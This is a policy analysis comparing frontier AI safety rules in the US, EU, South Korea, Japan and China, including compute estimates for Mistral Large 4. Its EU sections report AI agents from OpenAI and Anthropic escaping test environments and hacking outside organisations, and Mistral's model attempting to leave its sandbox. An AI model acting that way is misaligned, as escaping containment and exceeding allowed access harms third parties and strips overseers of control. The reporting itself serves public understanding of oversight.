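The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a steady gap between the United States and China, while CAISI shows a widening one. Lutnick encouraged this suspicion by presenting the first DeepSeek report as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI". There is still some reason to trust the V4 report, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and published a finding in DeepSeek's favour, that it was cheaper than the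 comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

### Is this unequal treatment?

CAISI publishes reports on the failings of named Chinese developers, while American developers agree to tests whose results mostly stay private. These reports use American models as the standard of comparison. The difference in treatment is explicitly based on origin, because the Action Plan specifically calls for published evaluations of Chinese models.

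The reply is that American developers undergo more demanding testing. They often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see the models' underlying capabilities. Some testing takes place in classified settings. CyberScoop reported that companies had also given American and British government researchers access to their training data and to the classifiers that screen requests. Most important, CAISI can test these models before release, when the developer can still fix them. It has usually had to test Chinese models after release, without the developer's help.

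This answers the charge that the US government examines American companies less closely than foreign ones, but not the charge that it protects their reputations. A hospital choosing between two models can read how easily DeepSeek's model can be jailbroken, but not what CAISI found in an unreleased American model. American developers can also decline the test, though they might lose the government's goodwill by refusing.

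There is a fair reason to publish more about open-weight models, but it applies equally to Chinese and American ones, so it justifies publication by type of model and not by country. A closed model's developer can act on a private warning and update the model for every customer, while the people running an open-weight model need the warning themselves. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

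According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, when CAISI and its British counterpart compared the Chinese model with American closed models in July 2026, they disabled the American models' system-level safeguards. Those safeguards are switched on in the public versions, so the test compared what the models could do, not what an ordinary user could get from them.

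The future of CAISI's domestic testing is also uncertain. Axios cites an estimate that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out the Action Plan but has $15 million. In August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained to the Commerce Department that some of CAISI's results "are no longer being published".

### The attempts to block state laws

After January 2025, no federal law required frontier developers to report safety tests, so the states became the main source of binding requirements. Federal preemption of state laws would have removed those requirements too.

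In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that barred states from enforcing most AI-specific regulation for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. Supporters argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies competing with China. Opponents, including state attorneys general from both parties, objected that Congress offered nothing to replace the state rules. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

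The moratorium would have applied equally to American and foreign developers. Its effect on frontier safety would still have fallen mostly on American companies, because nearly all the companies large enough to be covered by the bills then pending in California and New York were American. Those companies would not have had to report on safety to either the federal government or the states.

An attempt to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill failed late in 2025. Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. The order also asked for a draft federal law to preempt state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

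The task force still has to persuade a court. One of its grounds, that the states are unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce, is difficult to argue against a law that treats companies from every state alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The threat to funding may work better, since a legislature might weaken a bill to avoid losing money even if no court has ruled on it.

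### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. New York's legislature had passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June. That version prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final amendments dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

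| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
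| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The framework California requires from a developer must explain how the developer decides that a model could cause a catastrophe and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The developer may leave out trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state can seek a fine from a company that ignores its own framework.

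A $1 million fine is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, and even more so for OpenAI. The laws probably influence companies more through publicity and California's protection for employees who report dangers than through fines.

Both laws apply to foreign developers on the same terms, apart from New York's exception for its own universities, but their compute thresholds exempt many foreign firms. DeepSeek has disclosed that V3, the model on which it built R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold. R1, which answered 94% of malicious requests in CAISI's test, therefore almost certainly falls outside both laws, while safer American models are covered. The American thresholds mainly bind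 domestic companies, whereas the compute threshold in Brussels in 2023 exempted domestic start-ups and caught an American rival.

Enforcement would widen the difference between domestic and foreign developers. California's attorney general can sue a company with offices in San Francisco, but would struggle to collect a fine from one in Hangzhou that has no American assets and whose model weights anyone can download.

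SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer could then follow the federal standard alone, but would still have to report incidents.

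## Europe postpones some duties and begins to enforce others, 2025–2026

On July 3, 2025, a month before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to start, European companies including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-machinery maker ASML also asked the Commission to suspend the law for two years. More than 45 organisations backed the request, according to Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025). They told the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, in a letter that the law put the continent's AI ambitions at risk.

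The pause would have covered the rules for general-purpose models, including safety testing of the most powerful ones. It would also have covered the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, which were due to take effect in August 2026. The Commission refused the next day, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, as planned.

On frontier models, then, the signatories got only what the Act already gave them. The Act had always delayed the Commission's power to fine model providers by a year, until August 2, 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the rules became enforceable on that date. The delay gave developers of every nationality a de facto exemption. A company that released a very large model in September 2025 without evaluating it would have broken the law at once,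 but the Commission could not have fined it for another 11 months.

The full two-year delay would mostly have helped American companies, at least on safety testing, because they had trained most of the models above 10^25 FLOP. It would also have moved the start of the model duties to August 2027, so the Commission could not have enforced them when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

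### The Code of Practice

The letter's signatories had one good complaint. The Act required developers to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, but the Code of Practice, which was supposed to explain what that meant, was two months late. The Commission published it on July 10, a week after the letter and about three weeks before the duties began.

Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, then tests whether the model can help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people or escape human control. The developer sends the AI Office a report on the results when it releases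 the model. It must also report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, which it must report within five days.

The experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would ever have to follow it. In their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they explain that the Act defines systemic risk by the capabilities of the most advanced models. They thought 10^25 FLOP might have been a suitable threshold when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it, but doubted that it would stay suitable. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold starts to cover models well behind the frontier.

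By the start of August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. None of the large Chinese developers signed.

Mistral had thus asked for a pause and signed the Code in the same month. Signing added few obligations, because the Code's most demanding chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Mistral's legal pages list Large 3, its flagship of December 2025, as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. Meta gained no exemption by refusing, since Article 55 applies whether or not a company signs.

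### The Digital Omnibus

The companies got more of what they wanted on high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The AI part came into force on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

| Duty or power | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
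|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine the providers of those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
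| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software wrongly rejects 9% of qualified men and 12% of qualified women. Without a standard, neither the company nor an inspector can say with much confidence whether that is acceptable. Several countries also had no inspectors, because their governments had missed the deadline for naming the authorities that would supervise these systems.

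The original Act gave simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines to small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The Omnibus also extended much of this relief to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

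The relief can greatly reduce a company's maximum fine. The maximum for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A mid-sized company with a turnover of €100 million now gets the lower figure, so it risks a fine of up to €3 million instead of €15 million.

These limits apply regardless of nationality, so an American start-up with 100 employees qualifies as easily as a German one. Mistral almost certainly doesn't qualify. *Mistral Large 4* (news.at) reports that the company raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Its balance sheet is therefore far over the limit, and it could qualify only if it had fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of €150 million or less, which would be surprising for a company of that value.

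The rules for frontier models kept the 10^25 threshold, the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission, and the duties to evaluate models and report incidents. The AI Office, rather than national authorities, now also supervises many of the AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

### Was Europe unready, or worried about competition?

Lawmakers may postpone a duty because a standard or authority needed for compliance is not yet in place, or because foreign rivals have no such duty. In the first case, the delay should cover only the duties that depend on the missing standard or authority, and should end when it arrives. A delay for the sake of competitiveness could continue indefinitely, since there may always be a country with lighter rules.

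There is decent evidence that Europe was unready. Before using some high-risk systems, public bodies and certain companies must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and report the results on an official template. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), that template was still a draft in November 2026, and the Commission was taking comments on it until mid-January. The duty was originally due to begin in August, before the template existed.

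The final dates fit this explanation less well. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk duties some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. But even if the standards are ready in early 2027, companies will be free of the duties for the rest of that year. The Commission had also presented the package as a way to make European business more competitive, so missing standards were unlikely to be the only motive.

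Digital-rights groups, including the network European Digital Rights, saw the package as a rollback of people's protections presented as simplification. The delay hurts anyone whom a hiring program wrongly rejects before December 2027, because the employer won't yet have to provide the human oversight or accuracy checks that the Act requires. It also rewards companies that waited, since those that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained no advantage over them. Industry has many seats on the committees that were late with the standards.

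The critics are right about the downsides of postponement. But the Commission treated the two sets of rules consistently. The model duties, which had a finished Code, started on time, and the high-risk duties, which had no standards, were postponed. If officials had simply wanted to help Mistral, they would have postponed the model duties first, because Mistral had been complaining about those since 2023.

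Favouritism towards European business could also explain which rules the Commission postponed. The high-risk rules, which it postponed, fall heavily on European banks, manufacturers and employers, whereas the strictest model rules, which it kept, fall mainly on American companies. The dates alone can't show which explanation is right, but the Commission's treatment of a European model near the threshold may help.

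### Did Mistral Large 4 cross the threshold?

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on October 6, 2026. Mistral says the model has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and that it was trained from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in Mistral's own European data centres. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, says training took roughly two months and rounds the number of chips to 4,000, as does The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push*. Mistral's announcements don't include the FLOP total or the number of training tokens, so outsiders have to estimate the FLOP total.

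One method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × top speed of a chip × utilisation

A Blackwell chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. At full speed, 3,800 chips would perform 4.9 × 10^25 operations in sixty days (about 5.2 million seconds). Large 4 therefore exceeds 10^25 FLOP if average utilisation, the share of top speed that the chips actually reach, was above roughly 20%.

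DeepSeek's V3 has a similar design to Large 4. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for V3's main training run, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the chips averaged about 35% of their peak 16-bit speed. If Mistral's chips also averaged 35%, Large 4 took 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral's average may have been lower, because it was using newer chips and because failures and restarts reduce the average. At 15%, the total would be 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

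The other method uses the rule of six operations per active parameter per token:

training compute = 6 × 49 billion × number of training tokens

Large 4 reaches 10^25 FLOP at 34 trillion training tokens, which is within the range that other developers have reported. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for V3, and the Chinese company Alibaba used about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models.

| Method | Assumption | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^25? |
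|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 15% utilisation | 7.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Hardware | 35% utilisation | 1.7 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion, as for DeepSeek V3 | 4.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Tokens | 36 trillion, as for Qwen3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

The methods can also be checked against each other. Two months at 35% utilisation would have been enough for about 59 trillion tokens, a large number. Mistral may have used that many, since its data covered more than 160 languages. Utilisation may also have been lower, or part of the two months may have gone to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently because they spend much of their time generating the model's attempts.

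This later training also matters legally, because the Act's preamble counts all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that Mistral did about three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the final version. If Mistral used all 3,800 chips at 10% utilisation, that added about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to push a model from just under the threshold to just over it. Mistral could reply that it had already deployed the model on October 6.

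Large 4's training compute seems slightly more likely to be just above 10^25 operations than below it, and Mistral could settle this by publishing the figure. The total is almost certainly below 10^26. Even if the chips had run for 60 days at full speed in faster 8-bit arithmetic, which no real training run achieves, they would have reached only 9.8 × 10^25. Large 4 therefore falls outside the California and New York laws, although it may need a full evaluation in Europe.

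Mistral Large 4 is more likely than Large 3 to be clearly above the EU's threshold. Franzen notes that Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips. The cluster for Large 4 has about three times the combined top speed of those chips, and Mistral plans to expand further.

### What Mistral disclosed, and to whom

If Large 4 exceeded the threshold, Mistral had to notify the Commission, but no public record shows whether it did. After Mistral released the weights on October 29, news.at noted that the company's documents did not show how it had classified the model under the Act. Mistral may still have complied, since the model may be below the threshold and a company can notify the Commission without announcing it.

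Mistral could also argue that Large 4 deserves an exception because it is some way behind the frontier. Maier reports that it ranked tenth of 23 models compared on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis.

Mistral advertises Large 4 as one of the best models in the world at finding security flaws, which makes it hard for the company to tell a regulator that the model is too ordinary to need testing. It says that Large 4 ranks among the top five models in the world on a cybersecurity index and has the highest score of any model, 82%, on a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then repairing it. Part of that lead comes from some closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, refusing to do the task. The Commission could use such results to designate the model even if its training compute turned out to be below 10^25 FLOP.

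A systemic-risk model would have to meet all these duties even if it were open source. Large 4 probably wouldn't qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions anyway, because its licence is not strictly open source. People can download, modify and use the model commercially, but a company needs a separate agreement with Mistral to offer it to others as a service.

Mistral released its own safety test results along with the model's weights and architecture. In those tests, Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate among the open models Mistral compared. Mistral acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and that it had already seen some misuse in live traffic. Maier points out that the refusal rate does not measure how easily someone can remove the safeguards by training the downloaded model further. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets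 cybersecurity users* quoted Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, as saying that after release "it's impossible to contain access".

Some governments tested the model before then. For about three weeks, Mistral gave cybersecurity companies, selected partners and "state authorities" a version with fewer restrictions and stronger hacking abilities. Testing first was sensible because the company could still have changed its mind about publishing the weights, although customers were already using the preview online.

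Mistral has not named the authorities or published what they found. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is a natural candidate, and Mistral says the agency tests open and closed models. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* lists ENISA among those working with the released version. That does not establish that ENISA tested Large 4 before release, or that the AI Office, which enforces the model rules, saw it at all.

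### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has dealt much more publicly with two American companies. In October 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents that summer in which their AI agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

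According to Uuk, the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* says that the Commission received the answers on November 24.

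On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order changes to a model or remove it from the European market.

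The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. In the official's view, this happened when OpenAI's agents hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

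Under the official's approach, a test would fall under the Act only if containment failed, so a developer with poor containment would owe the Commission nothing if no agent happened to escape. The approach based on risk assessment would be more useful, since it would let officials ask about a weak test environment before an agent escaped from it. But the Commission would have to persuade a court that the research exemption allows this approach.

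### Does enforcement depend on nationality?

The Commission has questioned two American companies and, as far as anyone has reported, no European one. This is weak evidence of bias, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into real organisations. Stock told Reuters that Mistral's Large 4 had also tried to go beyond its test environment but that software had contained it, according to the CNA article *France's Mistral announces new AI model*. The official's reading of the Act would exempt a contained attempt by a developer from any country.

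The treatment of other American companies is also evidence against national bias. According to Punto Informatico, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told a meeting of expert advisers in October that Google DeepMind and Meta had also had incidents with agents, but the known requests went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Nationality can't explain why the Commission picked two American companies over two others. The choice may have depended on how serious the incidents were or how much each company had disclosed.

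No European model has hacked an outside organisation, so there is no case that would allow a fair comparison. Enforcement has so far followed incidents. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and if the first two formal cases are both against American firms, he may see them as targeting rather than a response to incidents. His objections could also lead the Commission to treat American companies more leniently than the law allows, to avoid a trade dispute.

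Any favouritism towards Mistral would be more likely to show up in a matter that gets no publicity, such as whether officials check a company's claim to be below the threshold. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, a think tank, and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' compute figures and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

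Large 4 would be a good model for the Commission to check first. The Commission can demand documents from any provider of a general-purpose model, and a token count and a log of chip-hours would probably be enough to replace the estimates above with an actual figure. Officials may already have asked for these records privately. If they have not, Mistral may be outside the evaluation obligation only because nobody has checked, and an American company with an equally borderline model would have reason to ask for the same treatment.

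## South Korea and other countries with developers of their own, 2023–2026

South Korea's AI Basic Act sets the compute threshold for safety testing at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. A Korean company that trained a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would therefore have no duty to test it for safety. The Act merged 19 bills. The National Assembly passed it on December 26, 2024, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and it took effect in January 2026.

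The Act is as much an industrial policy as a safety law. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists "strengthening national competitiveness" among the Act's purposes, along with protecting human rights and dignity. Kim Kyeong-man, who heads AI policy at the Ministry of Science and ICT, said that more than 80% of the Act's provisions promote the industry, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026).

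### The safety duties

Article 32 of the Act sets the duties for what Korean officials call high-performance AI. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the minister. A model has to meet three conditions before any of this applies:

1. Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. It uses the most advanced AI technology.
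3. It could have a widespread and serious impact on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The three conditions come from BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). BSA is a software industry lobby whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere. It describes the conditions inconsistently, writing first that a model must meet all three and later that the duties cover any model above the compute threshold. The ministry has described compute as one factor in its judgement and not an absolute test, according to ZDNet Korea's *"규제 사정권 밖이라지만"…AI 기본법 첫날, 책임 경계에 업계 '촉각'* (2026).

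On August 24, 2026, seven months after the law took effect, the ministry's detailed notice on how to comply was still a draft. The draft would require developers to file three reports on every safety incident. A developer that learned of an incident on March 1 would have to report it by March 2, describe its first response by March 9, and by March 17 explain the cause, the harm and its plan to prevent a recurrence.

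BSA finds the first deadline too short, since California usually allows 15 days. It also wants the ministry to wait until a working group finishes the review of the Act it began in March. The deadline seems tolerable if companies initially only have to report that something happened. BSA has a stronger objection to the rule on modified models. If one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 6 × 10^24 more, the total is 1.01 × 10^26. Under the draft, the second company could then take on all the duties for a model whose training data it has never seen, while the first would have none.

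### Does any model meet the criteria?

In January 2026 the ministry said that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. Kim called the duties a precaution against much more powerful models to come.

The statement was probably wrong about compute even then. The American company xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 of them pass 10^26 operations in about 33 days. The research group Epoch AI has estimated Grok 3's training compute at several times the threshold.

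In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds old software flaws by itself. Koreans call the alarm that followed the "Mythos shock". After the announcement, the ministry could no longer easily defend its overall position by arguing that no existing model threatened life or fundamental rights on a wide scale. 이 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속…프런티어 AI는 별도 추가"*, reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the National Assembly in October that the country needed AI that could respond to such threats and that its existing state-funded models would not reach that level. His description of foreign models is hard to reconcile with a claim that they are neither advanced nor dangerous.

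By December 2026 at least one American model very probably met all three conditions, although the ministry would have to ask the developer how much compute it used for training to be sure. The January statement probably still holds for Korean models.

The threshold would then cover only foreign developers, as the European one did in late 2023. Little suggests that the ministry intended this. It chose a number that President Biden's order and California had already used, and believed that the threshold covered nobody.

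### Small fines and a year without investigations

A developer that ignores the duties risks a small fine but no criminal penalties. The ministry first orders it to correct the breach and can fine it only if it disobeys. The Korea Herald puts the maximum fine at 30 million won (about $20,300), or 0.003% of a year's sales for a company with revenue of 1 trillion won. California's maximum is roughly 50 times higher.

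During the grace period, which runs until at least January 22, 2027, the ministry generally doesn't impose even that penalty. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, mentions an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo points out in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026) that the government has suspended the sanctions but left the duties in force. The same was true in the first year of the EU's model rules, except that Korean officials probably won't find out about a breach unless someone gets hurt.

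### The rule for foreign companies

One duty does depend on where a company is. A foreign AI company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any of these criteria:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won;
- an average of at least a million daily users in Korea over three months.

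A company that the ministry has fined for disobeying an order may also need a local representative. OpenAI and Google met the criteria when the law took effect, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026).

Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, describes this rule as part of a tradition of protectionist legislation, such as the network fees that favoured Korean telecoms companies over Netflix and Meta. The comparison is a little unfair, because the fees moved money from foreign companies to domestic ones, whereas a representative mainly gives the ministry somebody to send an order to. Without one, officials could enforce the law only against companies with offices in Korea, and Korean developers would have more reason to complain than foreign ones.

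The rule also leaves a gap for foreign developers that publish their weights for free. Such a developer might have no Korean revenue and no users it can count, even if thousands of Korean companies run its model. It would then not need a representative.

### The state-funded Korean models

The South Korean government is paying for Korean foundation models so that the country depends less on American and Chinese ones. It chose five teams in August 2025. SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage and LG AI Research were left after the second round of judging a year later, according to 서울신문's *국가대표 AI 경쟁 판 바뀐다… ‘프런티어 AI’ 프로젝트로 전환 검토* (2026).

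The Act's three conditions take no account of who paid for a model, so these teams have no special exemption. They are simply too small. In July 2026 the state was providing each team with 753 of Nvidia's B200 chips, as 서 (2026), in *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발"*, reports. A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives these times to reach 10^26 FLOP:

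| Chips | Utilisation | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 753 B200s | 100% (impossible in practice) | almost 2 years |
| 753 B200s | 35% | more than 5 years |
| 10,000 B200s | 35% | about 5 months |

A team could add its own chips, but it would need a large number to cross the threshold in a normal training run of a few months.

The last row of the table matters because Bae told the president in July that Korea could match Mythos with about 10,000 chips. The government has since set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer and faster Vera Rubin chips. It also plans a frontier project, which Bae confirmed in October would be in addition to the existing one. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member of the Assembly, put the state's contribution at about 4.7 trillion won and said that if this bought a 30% stake, the whole project would be worth about 16 trillion won.

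If the project goes ahead, its first large model could be the first Korean model to cross the threshold. The government would then be funding the developer, and perhaps owning part of it, while also enforcing the safety duties against it. It could easily exempt the model, because the threshold is set in an enforcement decree, which the government can amend without a vote in the Assembly. The working group is already expected to discuss whether compute is still a suitable criterion. There are good reasons to replace it, but a change that also exempted the state's own model would look suspicious. The ministry could avoid this by settling the criteria before the training run begins.

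### Too heavy or too light?

Korean start-ups say the law is too much for them. Mok cites a Startup Alliance survey of 101 AI start-ups, which found that 98% had no system for complying and nearly half admitted they didn't know the law's details. Lim Jung-wook, the Alliance's co-head, asked, "Why do we have to be the first to do this?" Some local companies also expect the law to be a greater burden on them than on foreign competitors.

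These complaints are mainly about the Act's other duties. Companies must label AI-generated content, and they must manage risks and provide human oversight when they use "high-impact" AI in ten areas such as health care, hiring and lending. A company that isn't sure whether its product is high-impact can ask the ministry, which may take 30 days to answer and then another 30. That could delay a start-up's launch by two months, but hardly any companies have had to wait. The ministry had received only about ten such requests by September, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). These complaints are not an argument against the frontier duties, because no start-up without a compliance department is about to use 10^26 FLOP.

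Korean companies object to the threshold itself, arguing, much like Mistral's Cédric O, that computation doesn't measure danger. *통합적 접근의 명암* (김 and 오마르, 2025), a paper from the American think tank ITIF, argues that compute thresholds and similar reporting rules add paperwork without making companies more accountable. That may be true of a threshold on its own, but the Korean criteria also include how advanced the model is and how much harm it could do.

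Other critics called the rules "virtually non-existent" when the ministry published the draft decree, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) reports. They thought the definition of AI subject to safety duties was far too narrow. Kim Ha-na, of the lawyers' group Minbyun, objected that the Act, unlike the EU's AI Act, gives no rights to people affected by AI systems and prohibits no uses, according to 경향신문's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*.

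Events in 2026 have strengthened the case that the law is too light for frontier models. On August 3, ten members of the Assembly led by Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party proposed letting the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. They argued that the present law has no adequate system for such models (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). In November the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticised the lack of procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI agent causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

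The government responds that it has to start somewhere. Kim Kyeong-man compared the Act to a bus that drives off with its doors still open, and promised to fix the faults along the way. *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (박, 2026) reports that in September Bae rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that slowing down is different for a leading country than for one still catching up. Bae also said that AI needs brakes that work. For frontier models, however, the Act's notice is unfinished, the fine is small, and the ministry has promised not to investigate.

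### Japan, China, Britain and Canada

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, imposes no testing duty on Japanese developers or on foreign ones such as OpenAI, so it has no threshold for testing. Article 7 tells companies to cooperate with government measures. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and gives companies guidance and advice, but it cannot fine them. When it presented the bill, the government said that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many people were anxious about the technology. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported in September that Japan had also adopted a code of principles for developers and providers of generative AI.

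China is much stricter with its own companies. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes the main chatbots. The authorities had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, mostly banned political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable.

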